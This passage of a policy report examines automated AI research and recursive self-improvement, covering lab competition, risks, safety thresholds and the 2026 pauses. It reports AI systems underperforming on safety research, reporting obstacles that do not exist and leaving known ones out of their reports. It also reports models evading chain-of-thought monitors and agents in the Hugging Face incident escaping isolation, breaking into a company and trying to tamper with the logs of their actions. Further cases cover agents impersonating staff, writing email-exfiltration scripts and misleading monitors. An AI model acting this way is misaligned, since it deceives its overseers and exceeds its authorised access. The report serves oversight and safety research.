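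In the earlier example with r = 1.5, the leader has a capability of 16 at month 18. If it releases models six months late, the public can use the model from month 12, which has a capability of 4. A rival three months behind has already reached 7.1 and learns little from that model. A rival a year behind is at about 1.8 and could more than double its capability by catching up with the public model.

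Theft would be more useful to a close rival, because it could provide the internal model itself. At month 18, a thief would go from 7.1 to 16 and catch up with the leader. After that, the outcome would depend on research speed. A thief with half the leader's chips for research would fall behind again, and faster under accelerating growth than under exponential growth.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, set a minimum level of capability available to laboratories behind the leader. A small laboratory can use such a model as its own AI researcher, alter it freely and continue its training. The best open-weight models have usually trailed the leading closed models by some months, but that lag is normally measured against models on public sale. If an open-weight model is four months behind the best public model, and that model is three months behind the best internal one,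 the open-weight model's users are seven months behind the leader.

A constant lag also matters more when progress accelerates. With r = 1.5, a model six months behind the leader has 44 per cent of the leader's capability at month 12, 25 per cent at month 18 and 11 per cent at month 21. Under exponential growth it always has 61 per cent. Open-weight models keep improving in both cases, so those who rely on them can do more each month even while they fall further behind. The developers of these models could also stop publishing them if they decided that a model capable of good AI research was too valuable to give away.

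Finally, laboratories may be waiting for the same chips. If experiments limit progress, access to chips matters more and an advantage in software matters less. Chip makers have some choice over who gets their chips, so a shortage would hold back all laboratories, but some more than others. Google, for example, sells its chips as part of complete systems and reports strong demand for them, while keeping enough computing power for its own models.

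### Sakana AI's bet on small budgets

Sakana AI, based in Tokyo, expects self-improvement to help those with little computing power. In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, it announces a research group devoted to recursive self-improvement. The company accepts that Japan cannot match the largest American and Chinese data centres. It wants to build the self-improving system that needs the fewest trials, so that the gains can accumulate on a national budget rather than a giant technology company's. It says it hopes self-improvement will become "a public good rather than a winner-take-all asset".

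Sakana AI points to three of its earlier systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a growing set of agents that rewrite their own code. It raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by 30 percentage points, more than doubling it. ShinkaEvolve, which improves programs by repeated variation and selection, solved difficult optimisation problems with only 150 trial programs. It also found a better way to balance the load in models that divide work among specialised parts. ALE-Agent beat all 804 human entrants in a programming contest.

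These are the company's own accounts, and they do not show that a small budget is enough to build a frontier model. The Darwin Gödel Machine improves the program around a language model, which is much cheaper than training a better model. The contest result also fits the argument poorly, because Sakana AI first credits it partly to "massive inference-time scaling", meaning the use of a great deal of computing power while the agent works, and later says the success did not come from using more computing power.

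A method that needs little computing power does not necessarily favour laboratories that have little of it. Suppose a small laboratory has 100 chips, a large one has 1,000, and a new method makes every chip ten times as productive. The small laboratory can now do what the large one did before, which may be all it wants. But if the large laboratory adopts the method too, it is still ten times ahead. Sakana AI intends to publish its research openly, including its failures, so larger laboratories will be able to use whatever works.

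The method would narrow the gap only if it helped small laboratories more than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that past progress in training helped large laboratories more, but the leading laboratories had little reason to look for methods that work best on few chips, so Sakana AI may still find some. A small laboratory could also do well in a specialised field where it has better data, or where capability beyond a certain standard is of little use.

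Sakana AI reports that its systems have produced changes that passed benchmarks but failed in use, and agents that got around the limits set for them. Such errors are especially harmful to a laboratory that can run only a few trials, because each false improvement uses a larger share of its budget. A large laboratory can retest a change on a bigger model and discard it if it fails.

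## Why a transition would call for caution

Most people who urge caution about a transition accept that its benefits could be very large. Rapid progress would bring those benefits sooner, but they worry that it would also leave less time to find mistakes, some of which might be irreversible.

### What there is to gain

Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring forward benefits from AI by years or decades. Their examples include medical cures and manufacturing that builds products atom by atom. Delay therefore means more deaths. If a disease kills 600,000 people a year, a cure found five years sooner through automated research saves three million lives. Faster growth would also reduce poverty sooner. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, while one growing by 10 per cent doubles in about seven.

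Better algorithms also make AI cheaper. When efficiency triples every year, a model that costs $90 million to train costs $10 million two years later. If efficiency rose ninefold a year instead, the same model would cost about $1.1 million after two years, which a university could afford. Cunningham and colleagues write that a self-improvement loop as strong as some people expect could have consequences on the scale of the Enlightenment.

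The benefits might arrive more slowly than the models. Chan and colleagues note that even AI far beyond human ability would have to wait for scientific experiments, supply chains and regulators. If a drug takes four years to design and six to test on patients, AI that designs it in a week only cuts the total from ten years to about six.

If a laboratory spends an extra six months checking a model, the cure in the example arrives up to six months later, and up to 300,000 more people die. The delay is justified only if the checks greatly reduce the chance of some larger or more lasting harm, so the case for caution depends on how likely such harms are and whether extra time would help prevent them.

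### Less time to test and respond

Suppose a laboratory spends three months testing each new model for safety. If its models gain 15 index points a year, as Anthropic's did before October 2025, they gain 3.75 points during the test. At twice that pace they gain 7.5 points, nearly half the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. When the test ends, the tested model is well behind the one the laboratory is using for its research.

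To keep the gap at 3.75 points, the laboratory would have to finish testing in six weeks. AI can shorten some tests, such as running a model through thousands of simulated tasks. It helps less when people need to watch a model over months of real use, or to agree on what a worrying result means. The laboratory could keep the new model away from research until testing ended, but it would lose three months of that model's work while its rivals carried on.

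Ord adds that larger jumps between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful models. For example, a tendency to hide mistakes might first appear in a moderately powerful model that keeps accounts, and an auditor would find it. If laboratories skipped models of that ability, the tendency might first appear in a model that runs a power grid.

Some dangers also grow faster than the defences against them. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture, transport and inject each dose of vaccine.

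Defenders have a better chance in software, where both sides can work at the speed of AI. The Indian Express's *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026) reports that in an October run, OpenAI's agents reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux operating system within 30 hours. For 948 of them, the agents showed that an ordinary user could take full control of the machine. The system also writes patches. The run cost about $1.2 million.

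A person must still review each flaw and patch before OpenAI reports it to Linux's maintainers. If this took an hour per flaw, one full-time reviewer would need more than five months to check those 948. Computer owners then have to install the patches, and OpenAI warns that they should assume a skilled attacker with a basic account on an out-of-date machine has full control of it. Monthly disclosures of security flaws more than doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Finding flaws faster eventually makes software safer, but it also gives attackers more flaws to exploit until people install the patches.

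### Faults that pass to the next model

A model with goals that its developers did not intend could use its role in training and testing its successor to pass those goals on. Ord warns that a single such model could deliberately corrupt every later one. Faults can also spread unintentionally. A model that gives confident answers too much credit when grading will train its successor to sound confident, and the successor may grade the next model the same way.

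A handover from one model to the next is sound if the new model is at least as trustworthy as the one that helped build it. If each handover independently has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row are sound is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance each time, it is about 90 per cent. Nobody knows the real chances, but a small risk in each generation adds up over many generations.

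| Assumption | Chance of a sound model after ten handovers |
|---|---|
| 95 per cent each time, independent | 60 per cent |
| 99 per cent each time, independent | 90 per cent |
| One method throughout, with a 95 per cent chance of working every time and otherwise never | 95 per cent |
| 99 per cent at first, one percentage point lower at each later handover | 57 per cent |
| 95 per cent each time, but developers repair half of the faults before the next handover | 78 per cent |

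Real handovers are unlikely to be independent, so the true chance could be higher or lower. Laboratories reuse their methods, so a method that has worked several times will probably work again. In the extreme case, shown in the third row, ten handovers are no riskier than one. But each model is more capable than the last and may be harder to check, as in the fourth row. A method can also work on nine models and fail on the tenth because the tenth is the first that can detect when it is being tested.

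In the first two rows every fault is permanent, although developers can retrain a model or go back to an earlier one. The possibility of repair is the best argument against the fear of inherited faults, and the last row shows how much it could help. But developers have to notice a fault before they can repair it, which is harder if the faulty model helps run the tests.

In 2026, OpenAI found a fault that could have this effect. Its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra worked badly on some safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. The model met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria on the tasks described as safety research and about 16 per cent on the others,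 according to results Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* on thezvi.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model was doing this strategically. He thought it might be treating such tasks as suspicious without openly refusing them. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half, which would fit that explanation. Safety researchers often ask a model to help with things that look harmful, such as building a deceptive model to study. If Williams is right, the behavior may come from misplaced caution rather than an intent to corrupt a successor. It would still slow the research that laboratories rely on to find faults, and OpenAI's automatic monitors did not flag it as misalignment.

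### Research that people cannot check

AI could outrun human oversight by producing more work than people can review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that this will happen long before the work becomes too difficult for reviewers to understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also point out that when Claude "leads" work at Anthropic, a person can approve it without understanding it.

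Reviewers may lose skill as well as time. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average were not significantly faster. Bodkin and colleagues also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code rose while human review comments per line fell. This is weaker evidence of careless review, because a reviewer may read good code closely and have no comments.

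A proposed remedy is for independent auditors to pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If nobody could, development of that piece would stop until somebody could. Such an audit would reveal work that nobody understands, though people can understand an experiment and still miss what is wrong with it.

Developers also check a model's chain of thought, the written record of intermediate steps that many models produce while working on a problem. A person or another model can search this record for signs of bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that such checks were harder with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

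OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better than the older model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged about half as many cases of serious misbehaviour. But when a monitor reads a model's reasoning, fewer flags could mean either that the model behaves better or that its reasoning reveals less. The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade, so it does not show that the model hides misbehaviour in ordinary use.

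Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times, so that more of the work can happen without appearing in writing. Some outside experts' greater worry was that other companies would take this further, until people could not read their models' reasoning at all (Fortune, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

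The trend continued in OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's first publicly released model to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests, showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Such omissions are a particular problem when supervisors read a research assistant's reports instead of its code.

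Laboratories increasingly use AI to check AI systems. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) describes how OpenAI sends AI agents to look for bad behaviour that its fixed tests miss. The agents can try far more situations than people could. But OpenAI says the results depend on the agents' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. It considers fixed tests, observation of real use and these searches more convincing together than any one of them alone.

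OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* takes a similar layered approach to safeguards, with isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and further protections after release. The layers protect more when they fail independently. If three layers each miss one fault in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all miss the same faults, one in ten still gets through. Models trained on similar data may well miss the same faults, so a check by another model adds less protection than a check of a different kind.

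### The Hugging Face incident and later cases

In July 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents a set of cybersecurity tests, intending them to work in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents communicated through an improvised message board, gained internet access without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

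Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the break-in to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery of suspicious internal activity to 19 July. OpenAI said the models were trying to solve the tests and that their actions were an unintended by-product of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks that offered no safe way out, and how far the company's safeguards covered internal tests.

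This explanation makes the incident more relevant to self-improvement. The agents needed only a score to raise and a way to raise it that nobody had blocked; they could exceed their limits without wanting power. Agents that do AI research also work towards scores, and their work affects the next model. OpenAI noticed the problem about six days after the break-in ended, even though people had designed the test and understood its purpose.

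More cases came to light in the autumn. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that agents in an alignment test involving an outside company, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff in three incidents in October. The agents did not reach any private data. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had not run them. The company suspected that this was a side effect of a safety measure, which trains models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

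California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's allegation that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The number will mean little until a court or an independent reviewer has examined the cases, because it would count an email script that never ran the same as a break-in at another company. OpenAI has since given four outside evaluators, including METR, access to internal models and systems. It had already started to publish reports of concerning behaviour, with six in September, which *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes. An increase in reports may therefore partly reflect greater openness.

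The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a conference in November that significant losses of control were already happening, so far in cyberspace, and could easily happen in financial markets. These cases show agents breaking limits that their developers had set, though none shows a model improving itself or taking lasting control of anything. That kind of behaviour would be hardest to correct if people were no longer following the research closely.

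### Power in few hands

Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them is far more capable than the rest. Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion could end that balance. A state might turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals that expected this might threaten or attack it first. A small group with secret access to the best models could use them to manipulate important decision-makers.

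There is also a slower route. Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. As a government automates their work, it needs fewer of them, so their refusal matters less.

The evidence for this danger is mostly indirect, since no company or state has yet had such an advantage. One condition for it is that the best research systems stay private. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could greatly speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected release pointed to investors, who want to see growing revenue.

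Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of technology, or advances that favour defence over attack, could preserve the balance of power. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind the leading models, no single actor can keep a capability to itself for long. But this works against some of the other precautions, because no one can withdraw a widespread model if it proves dangerous.

### Institutions that adapt too slowly

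If a law takes two years to pass, AI will advance 30 index points in that time at 15 points a year, or 60 points at twice that pace. By the time the law takes effect, it may regulate a kind of system that laboratories no longer use.

Financial regulators have already had difficulty writing rules for AI that changes quickly. Bodkin and colleagues describe American guidance on how banks should manage the risks of the models they use. The 2026 revision excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Chan and colleagues find a similar gap in the rules that require AI companies to report on their systems. Those rules either do not properly cover AI research inside the companies or do not specify which measurements to report.

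Slow institutions can also hold back harm. Cunningham and colleagues expect that politics and regulation could considerably delay the use of AI, even if the technical conditions for acceleration exist. A hospital that takes three years to approve an AI system is protected from that system's faults during that time. Research inside a laboratory usually needs nobody's approval, so it isn't delayed in this way. Its effects can also reach the hospital through other routes, such as a cyberattack.

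### What AI researchers fear most

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, from AI companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from universities and non-profits. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, the reason was that this automation would make every other risk from AI worse. In 17, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than society could understand or control it. Six raised the concentration of power, and another six raised the loss of jobs or human relevance.

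The figure of 20 depends on how the answers are sorted. Bodkin and colleagues read a chart in the same study as showing that 14 of the 25 considered it a serious or primary risk. Field developed the categories alone and sorted some of the answers with Claude's help, so no second person checked the sorting for consistency.

The people interviewed may also have been unusually worried. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. They found many of them through papers or workshops on self-improving AI, or through recommendations from earlier participants. Participants at AI companies took an intelligence explosion more seriously than academics did. Company staff said they had seen up close how sceptical predictions failed, while sceptics replied that companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate. One participant at a company expected change to be gradual and visible,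 because AI already contributes to its own development and there is no single moment when it will start.

Still, only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. The interviews show that the fear is common among people who know this work well, but not how common it is among AI researchers in general. The interviews took place before most of the evidence of 2026, including the Hugging Face incident and METR's estimate of a doubled pace.

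### Whether AI can do the safety research too

If automated researchers can find and correct faults as quickly as they improve capabilities, safety need not fall behind as progress speeds up. This is the main reply to the dangers above, and some evidence now supports it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten known faults in small models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and helping with disguised harmful requests.

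The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each fault, four of them first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. An agent read the survey and the results so far, and chose a training method to try.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before it saw any results, so that it could not change its explanation afterwards.
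3. A monitor, also running on Claude, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test questions as training data.
4. The agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it.
5. The result went to a shared forum, where the other agents could build on it.

On each of three to five public tests, the researchers measured the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed. The score was the geometric mean of these shares, so an agent could not get a high score by doing well on one test and neglecting the others. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one test and 10 per cent on another would have an ordinary average of 50 per cent but a geometric mean of only 30 per cent. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and kept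 another test hidden from the agents.

For all ten faults, the agents' best method improved the model's behaviour on the hidden test. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each on ideas for correcting seven of the faults. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150 an hour.

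The comparison favours the agents, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The three researchers interpret the outcome as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct ten faults in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65 per cent on an audit of those faults, compared with 72 per cent for the model that Anthropic released. This matters for inherited faults because it suggests that a trusted weaker model can help correct a stronger one. But the audit covered only those ten faults, so the scores do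 not show that the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

Monitors found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the monitor that reviewed its plans. None of the reported methods came from cheating. However, the count includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

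The larger limitation is that each of these faults already had a test. An agent cannot work this way on a fault that nobody has discovered, or one that appears only after days of independent work. A single week-long trial takes as long as 336 half-hour trials. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. They also did not check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

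*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a way that automated safety research could fail even if no model cheats and a solution exists. Some important questions have no clear test, such as whether good behaviour in today's models is evidence about much more capable ones. Agents could produce convincing answers that all contain the same mistake, and neither people nor other agents might notice. A laboratory can wait if it knows it has failed to make a model safe, but if it wrongly believes it has succeeded, it will use the model to build the next one.

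The danger would remain even if AI sped up capabilities and safety research equally. If AI doubled the speed of both, developers would have as much safety research to draw on for each new model as before, but people would have half as long to read the research, argue about it and decide what to do. The acceleration may also be unequal. GPT-6 Astra met fewer of the marking criteria when OpenAI described a task as safety research, so a laboratory that gave the same number of agents to each kind of work could still fall behind on safety.

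## Thresholds, slowdowns and the case against them

Anthropic and OpenAI have each defined in advance a speedup that would call for stronger precautions. But each company decides for itself whether it has reached that point, and can change the definition. In 2026 both paused some of their training, and their leaders called for a slower pace across the industry. They agreed to let in outside evaluators but did not agree on how fast to go.

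### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy's threshold for AI research is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

Both conditions are hard to check. Suppose "dramatically" meant that AI alone doubled the pace. On METR's central estimates, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, just short of that threshold. At the ends of the range METR considered plausible, the same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6, so the threshold might or might not have been met.

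Informed people disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on thezvi, thought it already had. Anthropic has not said so. According to its August 2026 *Risk Report*, it had also updated the threshold in its policy since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to clarify a vague definition, but changing it when the company is near the threshold makes it harder for outsiders to compare its successive assessments.

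Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop anything. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz lists the commitments in the February 2026 version that he considers most important. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and keep a public plan of its safety work. Its senior executives, its board and a trust that helps govern the company can each veto major advances in capability. He calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments because Anthropic can change it at any time.

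*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on thezvi, quotes the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy abandoned the company's promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the policy had always allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

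### METR's reviews and the share-sale filing

METR has twice reviewed what Anthropic's risk reports say about automated research. In February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but not the argument. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but its own tests and other later evidence suggested that the model could not automate research in the fields that mattered.

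METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument left out a possible large acceleration before full automation. By November, METR had found such an acceleration at Anthropic.

The August report covered models up to 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

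Such a review can tell the public only what the reviewers are able to see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. However, the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. METR saw far more for the study of acceleration but could publish little of the key evidence.

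Anthropic made its strongest statement about its own position when it amended the filing for its planned share sale, a few days before METR published its study. Ball, on Hyperdimensional, quotes the company's warning that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that Anthropic had not designated any current model as over the threshold and was still evaluating the data.

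Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately, and might miss one again. It did not expect that it could safely let Claude design its successors without meaningful human oversight, and was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. Companies often list remote risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so "may imminently" is weaker evidence than a finding would be. But misleading investors can have legal consequences, which gives the statement more weight than a blog post. In the statement ETV Bharat printed, McCandlish promised that Anthropic's coming analysis would cover where the company stood in relation to its policy.

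### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides dangerous capabilities into levels. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The framework then requires OpenAI to have strong security controls.

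A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can improve itself recursively through fully automated research. One sign would be an AI research scientist of superhuman ability. Another would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. At this level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

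The second sign requires much more than a doubled pace. If a new generation took 20 weeks in 2024, doubling the pace would cut this to ten, while the Critical level requires four. A company could therefore speed up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has and still be far from the level that calls for a halt. The definitions may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

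According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra had received a Critical rating in September, but that was for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

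According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responds to an unacceptable risk by delaying a model's deployment or adding safeguards. Delaying a public release does little about self-improvement, because the model can still do research inside the company.

### The pauses and appeals of 2026

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it said it was concerned by the Hugging Face incident and by early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported that month that OpenAI had stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant for its next products. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Constantin estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20 per cent more computing power.

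Anthropic made a similar announcement on 31 August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

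These pauses show that laboratories can stop valuable work at short notice. But both companies were responding to security failures, not to a measured acceleration in research. Anthropic's pause was also partial, and the company still finished training two unreleased models between August and October.

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay with a section on pacing recursive self-improvement. According to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Pachocki wanted AI to advance only as fast as confidence in its safety allowed. He favoured continued development with stronger safeguards, and coordinated slowdowns when necessary.

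Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI described the essay's three steps as outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk backed the essay. Employees made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

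On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on what they called superintelligence. The Associated Press described it as self-policing, and NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

| Step | What it committed anyone to do | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | OpenAI held back some work until it judged its safeguards adequate | OpenAI |
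| Anthropic's pause | Anthropic held back some training environments and tests for several weeks | Anthropic |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter | Nothing, since employees cannot commit their employers | Nobody |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Anthropic, and later OpenAI, promised to admit embedded evaluators | The companies themselves |
| White House accord | Six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody, since it has no legal force |

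In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz concludes from the share-sale filing that Anthropic will let the evaluators in but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

### Pausing when a rival may not

In June, Anthropic wrote that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* replied that the company had understated both the risks and the barriers to controlling them. One barrier is that two laboratories may continue even if both would prefer a joint pause.

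Suppose laboratories A and B are level in a race worth 100 points to the winner. If both pause for six months, or both continue, each can expect 50 points. If only one pauses, it can expect 20 and its rival 80. Each laboratory that continues also adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each would lose 200 points, so it lowers the expected result for both by 20. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

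| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A continues** | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B pauses, A gets 60 by continuing and 50 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 10 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true for B. So both continue and get 10 each, although they would have received 50 each if both had paused. This can happen even if neither is reckless or indifferent to disaster.

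**Verification.** A promise to pause is not enough, because a laboratory that secretly continues gets 60 instead of 50. Suppose inspectors catch a secret training run with probability p, and the other laboratory then resumes at once, so that the cheat gets only 10. Cheating is then worth 60 − 50p on average, which is less than 50 if p is above 0.2, so inspectors need to catch more than one violation in five. If they catch it only halfway through, when the cheat has already made half its gain, they need to catch more than two in five.

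**A large lead.** Suppose A is so far ahead that it can expect 80 points if both continue and 70 if it pauses alone. Pausing lowers its score by 10 points but avoids 20 points of expected losses, so A gains by pausing whatever B does. Semafor reported that Anthropic's policy ties a pause to a significant lead, and this is the logic of such a condition. But a laboratory that cannot see its rivals' unreleased models may not know how large its lead is.

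**Beliefs about risk.** In the level race, A loses 30 points by pausing alone and gains back only 20 from the lower chance of disaster. It would gain overall if it believed that its work added more than 15 percentage points to that chance, instead of ten. Laboratories with the same commercial interests may therefore act differently if they disagree about the danger.

As progress accelerates, a lead of a few months becomes more valuable, which makes it harder for a laboratory to pause alone. If a laboratory that paused alone could expect only 5 points instead of 20, it would lose 45 points by pausing.

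Anthropic is under commercial pressure to pursue recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads the company as telling investors in its filing that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves this, and he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's remark after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

### The case against a slowdown

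Dean Ball mainly objects to treating every use of AI in AI research as a step towards disaster. He accepts that people should not hand control of AI development to AI, and supports worldwide laws against it. But he fears that policies aimed at this narrow danger will end up banning progress in fields such as biomedicine, while ignoring economic growth, national security and competition with other countries. He compares this to the climate movement, part of which he thinks moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general.

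He also argues that a ban would make AI less safe. Every leading company uses AI to monitor its agents, strengthen its security and study how its models work. The software flaws that AI finds were already there, and hostile states may already know about them. A rule against laboratories using AI to improve AI would also prevent much of this work.

This is a strong argument against a general ban, but a weaker one against limits on how fast a laboratory expands automated research. Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion is also little help in deciding when to act. Suppose AI does a quarter of the research this year, half next year and nine tenths the year after, while managers still choose the goals. The recursion stays weak by his definition, but the managers may understand less of the work each year. Ball wants people to stay in control "in actual fact", and they could gradually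 lose that control even if AI never plans its own successor.

Ball does not consider weak recursion harmless, so he would require the largest companies to admit outside evaluators, disclose worrying incidents, secure their systems and undergo audits. He largely agrees with many of the people he criticises on these measures.

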